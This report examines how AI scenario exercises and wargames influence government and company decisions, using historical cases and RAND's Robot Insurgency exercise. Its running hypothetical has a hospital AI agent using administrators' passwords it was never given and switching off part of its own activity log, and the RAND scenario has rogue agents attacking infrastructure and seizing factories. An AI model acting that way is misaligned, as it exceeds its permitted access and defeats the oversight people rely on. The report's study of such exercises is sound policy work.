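# How AI scenario exercises and wargames affect decisions in governments and AI companies

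## What AI scenario exercises are

An AI scenario exercise is a rehearsal of something that AI might do, or that people might do with it, so that participants can think through their choices before they have to make them. Governments, think tanks and AI companies all run them. A small exercise can be run in a morning with a facilitator. Much of the method comes from military games, the largest of which have run for months.

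People in the field use the names of these formats loosely, so this report defines them as follows. A *scenario* is a description of a course of events that people use to think through choices, whether or not its authors think it likely. A *tabletop exercise* is a guided discussion in which participants say how they would respond to an invented event as it unfolds. In a *wargame*, players make decisions against or alongside other players and then face the consequences. *Scenario planning* means preparing several contrasting futures and testing a plan against each.

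### One incident in four formats

Suppose a company called Calder runs an AI agent that orders drugs for forty hospitals. Its engineers find that the agent has been using administrators' passwords that nobody gave it and has switched off part of its own activity log. Nobody knows why. Switching the agent off would also stop the drug orders.

A written AI scenario is a few pages of prose that follow a story to an ending, with no players involved. A health ministry official who reads one may come away with a question she did not have before.

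In a tabletop exercise, the organisers put that official in a room with Calder's head of security, two hospital managers and someone from the national cyber agency. A facilitator describes the situation and asks what each person would do in the first hour. At half past ten the facilitator announces that a newspaper has the story, and at eleven that a second hospital group has found the same fault. The participants may discover that the ministry has no weekend number for Calder, or that each organisation thinks another has the power to order a shutdown. The organisers wrote the announcements weeks earlier, so the facilitator still reports the second fault at eleven even if everyone agreed at ten to switch the agent off.

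In a wargame, it might not arrive. The same people sit in separate teams, and Calder's team decides to keep quiet while it repairs the agent. An umpire rules that a nurse noticed the odd orders and talked about them. By the next turn, the ministry has learned of the fault from the press and no longer believes what Calder tells it, and Calder's players have to continue from there.

In scenario planning, the ministry sets the Monday crisis aside and examines its ten-year plan to hand drug ordering to AI agents. Staff write three futures: in the first, such faults stay rare and minor; in the second, they are so common that hospitals keep a paper system running alongside; in the third, a single disaster leads parliament to ban the agents. Staff then ask what the ministry would regret about its plan in each future. The futures have to differ in kind. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*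 (2005) distinguishes scenarios from forecasts that only vary an assumption, such as oil at 20 or 40 dollars a barrel.

The least clear distinction is between tabletop exercises and wargames. Black and Darken (2024), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, collected several definitions of a wargame and concluded that the field has no common one. Most of the definitions overlap, though. NATO's lists players' decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a model of warfare in which events affect, and are affected by, the players' decisions. By contrast, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, requires a "game" to have rules but lets its organisers script the consequences in advance. A report's title is therefore weak evidence of which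 type of exercise it describes, and it is safer to check whether anything the players did changed what happened to them next.

### From the sponsor's question to the report

An exercise begins with a sponsor, the senior person who commissions it and should have a use for the answer. The UK Ministry of Defence's list of design steps puts the aim first, the use of the outputs second, and the scenario only fifth or sixth. That order is easy to get wrong because everyone wants to talk about the story. A designer can work out whom to invite and which decision the story has to force from a question like "Could the ministry order Calder to shut down within four hours, and whose signature would it need?", but not from "What would a rogue hospital agent mean for us?"

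The designers then write the scenario, decide the roles and prepare the *injects*, new information that they give players during the exercise to change the situation. For its larger exercises, FEMA has planners keep a master list of injects that records each one's sender, recipient, timing and expected response, and includes some spares in case the players do nothing. Next, the designers test the exercise, for which the British handbook recommends a series of trial runs and a separate rehearsal just before the event.

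The exercises are usually played in turns, each representing a period of fictional time. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early AI games with four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. Players negotiated, chose private actions and then public ones, and the facilitator told them how the world had changed.

*Adjudication* means deciding what the players' moves bring about. Suppose Calder's team announces that it has repaired the agent. In free adjudication, an umpire who knows software judges whether the repair works. In rigid adjudication, a rule settles it, perhaps with a die roll against a table of odds. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire can overrule the table, and in consensual adjudication, the players and umpires agree on the outcome. With every method, somebody's beliefs about the world go into the result. The UK Ministry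 of Defence warns that adjudicators can become the "dominant player", a particular danger when the sponsor wants to learn about the players' own decisions.

After the last turn, the players discuss the exercise. Avin and colleagues use this discussion to reveal what the players had hidden from one another and to collect objections to the facilitator's rulings, as a check on the facilitator's biases. The organisers then write the *after-action report*, their account of what happened and what they conclude from it. FEMA pairs that report with an improvement plan, a list of corrective actions that somebody must track until they are done. Without such a plan, the findings can go unused, and the British handbook counts a lesson as learned only when it has been applied.

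### Where the formats come from

Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, devised the modern wargame in the 1820s as a set of instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres. The chief of the Prussian general staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced the game to the army, and other countries soon copied it. The opponent and the umpire in today's AI games come from this tradition.

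In the early 1990s RAND, the American research institute, returned to a format without an opponent. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) was designed to survey how Washington's defence community would think about the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers rejected a two-sided game because each game might unfold differently, leaving them unable to compare groups' decisions, and because running it would have kept them too busy to watch. Instead, teams of six to twelve acted as advisers to the president. They met first on "the day of" a change in the nuclear balance and then on "the day after" someone had used a nuclear weapon, and wrote the president a memo each time. Finally they stepped back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and asked what policy might have prevented or softened the crisis. More than 200 people took part, across four scenarios. By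 the definitions above, a *Day After exercise* is a tabletop exercise, because the nuclear weapon is used whatever the teams recommend in their first memo. RAND has since applied the format to AI, as in its Robot Insurgency exercise.

Scenario planning developed mostly in business. In 1965 the oil company Shell introduced a computer-driven planning system that looked six years ahead and, as Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios*, assumed "more of the same". Pierre Wack, who led much of the work that replaced it, found that his team's first scenarios were no better, because managers could do nothing with them even though they were consistent and covered a wide range. In 1972 the team produced two families of scenarios. One described a coming disruption of the oil supply. The other assumed that there would be enough oil and spelled out what that would take. One version required three miracles at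 once: huge discoveries in every oil province, producer countries willing to drain their reserves as buyers wished, and no war or accident in a world with no spare capacity. The second family was meant to make business as usual look implausible to the people who believed in it. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, cite an American government estimate that 85 per cent of the scenario studies it surveyed drew on Shell's process. They also report that Shell nearly ended the practice at least three times.

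Role-play games about the future of AI came much later. When Avin and colleagues described theirs at the end of 2019, they had worked on it for two years and run more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people each. They knew of no earlier use of role-play to study AI futures. At first, players picked their own roles and tried whatever they liked. A more structured version, part of the project that became Intelligence Rising, gave eight players fixed roles in the American and Chinese governments and at the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent.

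### What an exercise can be for

The Calder morning could serve several purposes. The ministry might want to explore a problem that nobody has mapped, test a plan it already has, train its staff, or introduce them to people they will need in a real emergency. Or somebody might want to persuade the minister that the problem is serious. An exercise can do well at one of these and badly at another, and each has to be judged by different evidence.

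Exercises that test a plan are the easiest to judge. In 1905 the British general J. M. Grierson ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. A test like this succeeds by finding faults. If it finds none, the exercise may have been wasted, or the plan may be good, which is harder to show. The method also works outside war. In a Bundeswehr handbook, the German general Carsten Breuer recalls using it to check the federal Covid team's preparations for the next wave of infections.

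An exploratory exercise succeeds if it gives the sponsor questions or options that were missing before, and if these hold up when checked by other means, since there is no plan to compare the result with. For example, *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an information-warfare exercise that RAND ran six times for the Pentagon in the first half of 1995. It produced a list of features that distinguish attacks on computer networks from older kinds of war, and a recommendation to put one office close to the president in charge. The organisers said it was also a useful place for officials to start coordinating with industry. That benefit would need a different measure, such as whether officials and industry were still talking a year later, and it depends little on whether the scenario was realistic.

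The test of an exercise as training is how players act afterwards, in another exercise or a real event. Organisers more often report that players enjoyed themselves. Avin and colleagues, for example, note that most of their players wanted to play again, which is weak evidence that they learned anything. Admiral Nimitz gave stronger-sounding testimony in 1950, when he said that the US Navy's games had left nothing in the Pacific war a surprise except the kamikaze attacks, but he was addressing the college that had run the games and may have been generous to his hosts.

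Persuasion can be an official aim of scenario exercises. FEMA's definition of a tabletop exercise includes changing people's perceptions of plans and policies among its possible aims. Ted Newland, who started Shell's scenario work, said in a remark quoted by Wilkinson and Kupers, "You are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded." *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, argues that Shell also used the scenarios to convince Western governments and publics that the big oil companies had a lasting role. Asking people for their opinions before and after an exercise can measure persuasion, but not whether the new opinions are better. In RAND's 1995 series, participants almost invariably came to see the threat as graver as the exercise went on. Molander and colleagues had the same experience and attributed it to the hard problems they kept finding,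 but spending several hours in an alarming story might have had the same effect.

The American wargaming writer Francis McHugh advised against trying to do all of this in one event. In a 1966 passage that the UK Ministry of Defence still cites, he recommended choosing either experience for the players or information for the decision-maker as the main goal. The two goals conflict during play. If an umpire nudges events so that trainees meet the intended lesson, the game is no longer good evidence of where their own decisions would have led.

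### From the game to a decision

Even if the Calder exercise revealed that nobody knows who can order a shutdown, the finding might not affect any decisions. A player would have to understand it and tell someone with authority, who would then have to change a plan, a budget or a rule.

Grierson's game seems to have affected actual plans. One of its architects got the results raised in Parliament, and the UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with new mobilisation and cross-Channel plans, and with the British army being in the right place in 1914. The claim deserves some skepticism, because the Ministry's handbook was written to revive wargaming and lists among the game's consequences the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had signed in April 1904, the year before the game.

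The same handbook describes a wargame whose finding was not acted on. At the Russian naval academy in 1902–03, two captains played out a war with Japan, and the report argued that Japan's best opening would be a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at anchor, without a declaration of war. Japan made such an attack at Port Arthur in February 1904. Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky had umpired the game but does not appear to have paid attention to the report.

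Sometimes leaders learn from a wargame only what their staff already knew. The head of FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, had spent two years on the idea of a merger with part of General Dynamics when a wargame pointed to a different partner. He had his team replay it several times with changed assumptions, got the same result and accepted it. When he asked why nobody had told him the idea was so dumb, an employee said it was because the idea was his.

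Shell's 1972 scenarios convinced top management but did not change how most of the company's critical decision centres acted. The company's own anniversary history, Shell (2013), says its decision makers were "mentally prepared" for the oil embargo of October 1973 because they had already imagined it. Wack, who was there, gives a more modest account. Top management took the scenarios seriously enough to adopt the method and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. The second tier of managers sat through long presentations and seemed appreciative, but in the following months no more than a third of the critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. Wack concluded that managers choose among the options their existing picture of the world contains, and that a scenario has no effect on them if it leaves that picture unchanged. From then on, his team tried to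 change the picture. It designed the 1973 scenarios first to destroy the managers' belief that demand for oil would keep growing in an orderly way, and then to give them good material for building a new view themselves.

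## How to tell whether an exercise changed a decision

Wack could count how many of Shell's decision centres had acted on the scenarios because he worked there. Most people who want to know what an exercise achieved have less evidence, perhaps a new rule that appeared some months later and an organiser who is sure the exercise led to it. They can easily confuse how far the effect reached with how good the evidence is that the exercise produced it.

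### Four levels of influence

The *level of influence* measures how far an effect reached. At level 1, participants report that they learned something. After the Calder morning, the health ministry official might say she now knows that nobody has clear authority to order a shutdown. At level 2, the effect reaches a document, such as a *playbook* (a written procedure for who does what in a given kind of incident). At level 3, somebody changes funding, rules or staffing, for example by paying for a duty officer at weekends. At level 4, the effect reaches what people do in a real event, for example when an agent goes wrong on a Saturday and the duty officer orders it shut down.

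The American armed services claim effects at all four levels. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, collected many of these claims. After a 2022 game about supplying forces across a contested Pacific, the Navy reported a better shared understanding of the difficulties (level 1). The Space Force says the Schriever Wargames, which began in 2001, influenced the National Space Policy and several other strategy documents (level 2). In 2020 the Marine Corps announced a ten-year reorganisation that would eliminate or shrink some types of unit, and it cites wargames as one reason for its choices about what to buy and what to give up (level 3). The Pentagon also says wargames made key contributions to planning operations in the Pacific during the Second World War (level 4).

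The bigger claims have no better evidence than the smaller ones. In each case a military organisation is describing its own games. The Marine Corps also cites live exercises, experiments and other analysis, so its account, even if accurate, does not show how much the wargames contributed.

The evidence tends to get weaker at the higher levels. When an official leaves an exercise saying she had no idea the ministry lacked a weekend number for Calder, she almost certainly learned it from the exercise. By the time she handles a real emergency, she may have changed jobs, read a dozen reports and lived through two other incidents, which makes the exercise's influence harder to identify. A small effect with good evidence is often more useful to an evaluator than a large one supported only by someone's word.

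### Tracing a decision back to its cause

Surveys and randomised tests can measure some effects if they are planned before the exercise. Once an exercise is over, the most useful method is usually *process tracing*, which means testing a causal claim about one case by checking for the evidence that each rival explanation predicts.

Suppose that five months after the Calder morning, the ministry adopts a rule that lets it order any supplier to switch off an AI agent within four hours. The organisers say their exercise was responsible. An evaluator should first ask what the ministry would have decided without the exercise, which is called the *counterfactual*. It might have adopted no rule, the same rule a year later, or a rule with a 24-hour limit. Each possibility implies that the exercise had a different effect, and each needs different evidence.

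Next, she lists the rival explanations and works out what she would expect to find if each were true.

| Explanation | What the evaluator should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The exercise changed the decision | Drafts from before the exercise lack the four-hour power, and drafts from soon afterwards include it |
| The ministry had already planned the rule | An earlier draft, consultation paper or budget request contains it |
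| A real event forced the decision | The rule follows an actual failure, and ministries that held no exercise adopt similar rules at about the same time |
| The same people wanted it anyway | The officials who commissioned the exercise were already arguing for the power, and chose a scenario that required it |

Then she checks the evidence, starting with timing, which is the easiest to check. If the minister signed the rule the week before the exercise, the exercise can't have changed that decision. If the rule came afterwards, the exercise may have changed it, but so may anything else that happened before the signing. Methodologists call this a hoop test, which the true explanation must pass but false ones often pass too.

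Documents sometimes contain what the same literature calls a smoking gun, a piece of evidence that would be very surprising unless one particular explanation were true. An example would be a draft in which a lawyer added the four-hour limit, with a marginal note about the gap that the exercise exposed. The absence of such a note is only weak evidence that the exercise had no effect, because most lawyers do not write them.

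Testimony is the easiest evidence to get, but leading questions can easily bias it. People asked "Did the exercise influence the rule?" may say yes to be polite. It is better to ask where the four-hour limit came from and see whether anyone mentions the exercise unprompted. The interviews should also include people who opposed the rule. Even honest participants can disagree about what happened. In *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, Gordon quotes the wargame designer Becca Wasser on how participants can draw different lessons from the same game.

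Spending is harder to fake as evidence of a changed decision, because a ministry that pays for a weekend duty officer has less money for other things. The evaluator still has to check that the spending is new. If the post was in last year's budget under a different title, that is evidence that the ministry had already planned it before the exercise.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An official may have wanted the shutdown power for years and used the exercise to win the argument. In that case the exercise may well have mattered, depending on whether she would have won without it.

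### How far one piece of evidence should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to show how much a finding is worth. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 0.3 probability that the exercise changed the rule. She then finds an official credit line: in the foreword to the rule, the ministry says that the exercise informed it. (CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, credited its exercises in a similar way in its AI playbook.) She judges that the ministry would include such a line with probability 0.8 if the exercise had mattered and 0.1 if it had not. Her new probability is

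(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

In a hundred such cases, the exercise would matter in 30, and 24 of those would have a credit line. It would make no difference in the other 70, but 7 of those would also have a credit line. So 24 of the 31 credit lines would be deserved.

The result depends most on the 0.1 chance that an exercise that changed nothing still gets a credit line, and that figure may be too low. Ministries like to thank participants and to show that they consulted somebody. If half of the exercises that changed nothing were credited, the probability that this one changed the rule would fall to about 0.41. An evaluator can check how often the ministry credits exercises in general. The result also depends on the starting estimate, and someone who thought that only one exercise in ten changes a rule would end up at 0.47 rather than 0.77.

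If the press release also credits the exercise, her estimate should barely change, because the press office probably copied the credit from the foreword. Multiplying by the same ratio again would count one piece of evidence twice.

### Dark Winter and smallpox vaccination

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials played the National Security Council in a simulated covert smallpox attack at Andrews Air Force Base. *Dark Winter*, a page from the organisers at the Center for Health Security, describes three council meetings covering 14 fictional days. On 13 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would start vaccinating against smallpox, a disease the world had eradicated more than twenty years before.

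*Dark Winter*, a script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, resembles the real decision on smallpox vaccination in ways that could suggest the exercise influenced it. The script sets the first council meeting on 9 December 2002, four days before the real announcement, and the players receive a memo with the question they must decide, which is what should govern smallpox vaccination. The closeness of the dates is a coincidence, but the government did face the same policy question.

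Sam Nunn, the former senator who had played the president, also described Dark Winter to a House hearing that summer. According to Cole (2001), in *Terrorism*, he said that the national stockpile of 12 million vaccine doses had lasted 12 days. Few people were much alarmed at first, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school. After September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), a report by a committee that advised the government on the programme, notes that Cheney reportedly favoured widespread vaccination before any attack because of doubts that the health department could vaccinate people fast enough during one. Watching the exercise would naturally raise that worry.

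The exercise could plausibly have influenced Vice President Cheney's position on vaccination. But the committee found little information about how the decision was made at the highest levels of government, so it is unclear whether Cheney got the argument from the tapes or how much weight the president gave it.

The evidence fits two of the rival explanations well. Part of the policy was written before the exercise could have affected it. In June 2001, the same month as Dark Winter, the government's advisory committee on immunisation updated its guidance to cover a smallpox attack. It advised against vaccinating people in advance but said this might become right for medical and public health workers if the risk increased. Real events then made the risk seem greater. After somebody posted anthrax to American offices in the autumn of 2001, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)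 asked the committee to look at smallpox vaccination again. The Institute of Medicine thinks the decision can be understood only in light of that year's attacks. By the end of 2002, the United States also faced a possible war with Iraq, which the government suspected of holding smallpox stocks. Scardaville (2002), in *Public Health and National Security Planning*, a paper for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, cited the possible war as a reason to offer the vaccine to the public.

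The idea that the same people wanted the programme anyway is less plausible, because D. A. Henderson, who had founded the Johns Hopkins centre behind the exercise, opposed widespread vaccination as unsafe.

The size of the smallpox vaccination programme is probably the best place to look for Dark Winter's influence. In June 2002 the advisory committee recommended vaccinating only designated response teams, which its chairman put at up to 20,000 people. By December the plan was to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers, and as many as 10 million in a later stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy* reports that the plan for health workers followed an advisory panel's October recommendations, so the increase did not come entirely from the White House. A historian with access to the panel's deliberations and the vice president's papers could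 try to find out who pushed for the increase and whether they mentioned the exercise.

My own grading of the case would be cautious if I had to bet on it, and

 the evidence would support two different grades. That Dark Winter got the vice president's attention (level 1) is fairly well supported, although the account comes from a single magazine. That it contributed to the vaccination programme (level 3) is possible but unproven. The best argument in its favour is that the anthrax letters pointed to anthrax, and something had to make officials think of smallpox. Intelligence about Iraq could have done that too.

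The programme shrank quickly. Drawing on nearly twenty interviews and the advisory committee's minutes, Rose (2006) found in *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* that the federal government initially provided no extra money to carry out the programme or to compensate people harmed by the vaccine. Health workers' unions turned against it, some people developed heart inflammation after vaccination, and by the end of 2003 only about 39,000 people had received the vaccine. An evaluator who looked only at the president's announcement would have greatly overstated the lasting effect.

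### Proud Prophet and nuclear planning

In Proud Prophet, a top-secret American wargame that began in June 1983, the people whose decisions were at stake took part. According to Frank Jones of the US Army War College, in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final American decisions through stand-ins so that the other players would not know they were involved. Several hundred people played, using NATO's actual doctrine and a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war. When Warsaw Pact forces began to break through in Germany, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team replied in kind. Both sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other, and the game ended with half a billion simulated deaths.

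Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says Weinberger and Vessey then abandoned several strategic ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's have landed. *The Secret Pentagon War Game That Offers a Stark Warning* (Langewiesche, 2024) brought the game to a wide readership in the *New York Times*.

Bracken is a good witness to what Weinberger took from the game. He says Weinberger concluded that the Americans were "woefully unprepared" for a crisis because they did not understand its dynamics. The claim about strategy needs more evidence than Bracken's account. Jones relies mainly on Langewiesche, Bracken and Phillip Karber, who was instrumental in creating the game, and the last two have an obvious interest in its reputation. Weinberger died in 2006. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Getting a Message Out* (2024), a blog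 post about Langewiesche's article, suggests that his papers might be worth checking but that getting them would require slow freedom-of-information requests. The Pentagon has released the after-action report but redacted much of it, including the findings and their "real world implications".

The date of one policy document counts against the stronger versions of the story. In July 1983, the month after the game began, Weinberger issued a new policy on the use of nuclear weapons. It let planners tailor their targets to what they thought the Soviet Union intended, which in theory gave the United States more control over escalation. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA 2019), the policy grew out of a review President Carter ordered in 1977 and a study the Joint Chiefs accepted in 1982. DIA is praising its own analysts here, so its account of the cause deserves the same suspicion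 as Bracken's. The date is still useful, because if the game had just convinced Weinberger that nobody can control a nuclear exchange, he would have had good reason to hold the policy back.

This is not decisive. A policy six years in the making can be issued simply because so much work has gone into it, and Weinberger may have changed the war plans later. A better test would compare planning documents from before and after the game. *Protracted Nuclear War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the earlier documents. Guidance that Weinberger signed in March 1982 embraced protracted nuclear war, and a presidential directive that May called for the ability to sustain one. If the classified guidance of 1984 and 1985 dropped those ideas, the case that Proud Prophet changed the plans would be much stronger, although the East–West war scare of November 1983 could also explain the change.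 There is decent testimony that the game changed what Weinberger believed, but little public evidence that it changed the plans.

### Warnings that governments did not act on

A game can change very little even when senior people play it and top officials hear the results. In *Sigma*, a series of Pentagon games about Vietnam, the first 1964 game indicated that the United States would not beat the Viet Cong and would get stuck in a war lasting several years and involving more than 500,000 American troops. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, recounts in the institution's *Games People Play* that the organisers briefed officials up to the level of the defence secretary, but that the results had very little influence on President Johnson's decisions.

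The reaction inside the Pentagon helps to explain why. Advocates of heavy bombing, such as General Curtis LeMay, complained that the umpires had underrated it, and those who preferred gradual escalation disliked the result too, so supporters of either policy had a reason to blame the game. According to Schneider in another Hoover Institution discussion, they played again in September and got a very similar result.

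Since Covid-19, two pandemic influenza exercises have been the usual examples of ignored warnings. In October 2016, British ministers and officials spent three days responding to a simulated severe outbreak in Exercise Cygnus. The organisers' report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities would not meet the extreme demands of such a pandemic. In Crimson Contagion, which ran from January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services and twelve states practised responding to a flu virus that spread from China. The draft report described confusion over who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. Neither government had fixed most of these problems when Covid-19 arrived.

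Britain's failure to act is more informative than the American one because Britain had more than three years to act. The American draft was dated October 2019, only a few months before the pandemic and much less than a budget cycle, so the lack of action is weak evidence of what officials would have done with more time. Cygnus also had some effect. British officials drafted emergency pandemic legislation in the years after it, and the government drew on that draft for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. An evaluator who checks an exercise's recommendations one at a time will often find that some were followed and others were not, even when the exercise as a whole is described as "ignored".

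### Why the public cases mislead

Anyone trying to find out how often exercises change decisions would want a complete list of exercises and what followed each one. The Pentagon has no such list, even for its own wargames. It set up a central repository in 2015, but the officials in charge of it told GAO that its entries were incomplete. Most organisations were not required to contribute. Some officials found the repository hard to navigate or of little use, several had never heard of it, and others thought the Pentagon had stopped maintaining it. GAO concluded that some results were never recorded or stayed within the organisation that produced them.

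Officials also told GAO that it is difficult to link any one wargame to a specific policy outcome. They see games as part of a longer research programme that includes modelling and live exercises, and say that no single game should justify a major decision. An evaluator may therefore need to trace the whole series, and a sponsor who credits one famous game is probably simplifying.

Even a complete archive would need careful reading, because the people who run games often depend on those who commission them. Officials told GAO that some internal teams may avoid results that would embarrass their sponsors, and that contractors have a financial reason to please their sponsors. One military command began to wonder whether an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling.

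The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. Seven were still open at GAO's latest update, including the one on sharing wargame data, for which the department had not provided a progress report as of December 2025. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force had completed their recommendations, which covered training and qualifications for wargamers. Heath, a colonel who led the Joint Staff's gaming division, was more optimistic, expecting the Pentagon's own initiatives to overcome barriers to sharing information. But five years into the wargaming revival that began in 2015, a contributor to the defence website War on the Rocks wrote that "we still don't know if the department's wargames are working."

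Without a full list of exercises, outsiders learn about them from people who have a reason to talk about them. Organisers publicise the exercises that went well and rarely write about those that led to no action. The team behind Dark Winter, for example, described its lessons in a medical journal within a year (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002, *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*).

Secrecy can hide evidence that an exercise changed a decision, and it hides failures until somebody leaks them. If Proud Prophet changed the war plans, the evidence may be in the pages the Pentagon blacked out. The public learned about Millennium Challenge 2002, a very expensive American military exercise, from the press. According to War on the Rocks, the team playing the enemy had discovered that the results were scripted to ensure an American victory. The reports on Cygnus and Crimson Contagion also reached the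 public through newspapers, after the pandemic had begun.

That timing also creates a bias. Journalists look for old warnings after a disaster, and have no reason to look for exercises that warned of disasters that never happened. The well-known ignored warnings are therefore nearly all correct, which makes exercises look better at predicting disasters, and officials look more foolish, than a full list of ignored warnings would.

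Secrecy also makes a missing credit line weaker evidence that an exercise did not matter. In the Calder example, finding no credit line would lower the probability that the exercise mattered from 0.3 to about 0.09, because an open ministry would probably have credited an exercise that mattered. Suppose instead that the exercise was classified, and that the public would see a credit line with probability 0.1 if it had mattered and 0.02 if it had not. Finding no credit line would then lower the probability only to 0.28.

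Publishing a report on every exercise would do more than any calculation to show how often exercises change decisions. In 2022 the Marine Corps told its wargaming laboratory to post unclassified summaries of the games behind its reorganisation, and it planned to release unclassified versions of all its service-level wargame reports within 90 days of each event. If it did this for a few years, an outsider could count the games that did not change a decision.

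## Writing the scenario and the assumptions it builds in

An evaluator who traces a rule back to an exercise also has to ask where the exercise's conclusion came from. In the Calder exercise, the ministry learned that nobody knew who could order a shutdown. If the designers had instead written a scenario in which a criminal gang stole the administrators' passwords, the same officials might have concluded that they needed better password security, and the four-hour shutdown rule might never have come up. Neither conclusion would be wrong, but the designers' choice of scenario would have done much to determine which one the officials reached.

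RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is a good case for studying how scenarios are written, because its organisers explained many of their choices in print. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Robot Insurgency is one of a series of Day After exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A session lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen participants, who need no preparation. In these four runs, participants played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

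In the first turn, the committee meets after a massive cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that control water and power. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and the intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who then discuss their objectives and the options their fictional staff have prepared.

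The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have started to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players review their earlier advice and recommend what to do now.

Notetakers recorded the capabilities and playbooks that players asked for and those that the discussion seemed to imply. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then compared the notes and judged which issues the players' decisions had depended on. Some of the findings are therefore the analysts' inferences. For example, players wanted to know which machines they could shut down, and the analysts took this to imply a need for shutdown switches and manual backups.

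The main finding was that players in every run tried to work out who had attacked, because their response depended on it. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to pre-empt China elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected.

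Players in every run wanted to shut down compromised machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed many companies, some of them foreign, to cooperate. They also asked for a response plan written in advance, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China. Their ideas for fighting the agents ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

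### Conclusions that the design made likely

Much of this was predictable from the script. The first turn hides the attacker's identity, and RAND's summary lists how to respond to that uncertainty as one of the turn's decisions, so the players were bound to discuss attribution. The summary also describes the government as already considering a shutdown of digital systems.

The players' own contributions are more informative. They found that the best responses to different attackers rule each other out, and they doubted that a targeted shutdown was feasible, though the script required neither conclusion. In two runs they also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. I would give more weight to that unresolved disagreement than to the unanimous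 wish for a plan.

The design of the exercises in this series almost builds in the wish for a plan. Smith and colleagues explain that the second turn usually makes the crisis worse, though sometimes it only takes the crisis in an unexpected direction. In some sessions, the facilitator then asks what somebody could have done beforehand. The researchers wanted to learn which issues the players tried to understand, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks they thought somebody needed to write. "What we already have would be enough" is not a natural answer to any of these questions. The exercise can help people decide what to put in a plan, but it is weak evidence that the plan should be funded ahead of other things.

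RAND starts with a crisis because its researchers expect American policy to develop mostly through responses to incidents. They expect this because the effects of AGI could be very large and the form they would take is very uncertain. If they are right, it makes sense to rehearse incidents. But the exercise is built on this view of policymaking, so it cannot test it.

The staff's list of options can narrow the discussion, because people tend to discuss the paper in front of them. If the Calder players received a page offering "shut down the agent", "restrict its access" and "keep watching", they might never mention sending pharmacists back to paper orders. There are still good reasons to provide a list, since real committees also work from papers their staff prepare, and players have little time to invent alternatives in two hours. The Robot Insurgency report does not list the staff's options,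 so a reader cannot tell which recommendations the players thought of themselves. Organisers could solve this with little effort by publishing the list and having each player write down a proposal before seeing it.

Setting the exercise in the National Security Council favours security answers. The players had to assess what the crisis meant for national security, and they asked for ways to deter opportunistic states, counterattack the agents and set rules of engagement for an enemy that operates in computer networks. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks, drawing on five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research. Its answers include safety requirements from large customers and insurers, retraining for workers, and credible public information. The comparison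 is imperfect because the paper began with a different question and used other evidence. Still, a Principals Committee seems unlikely to discuss insurance terms a week after 26 deaths.

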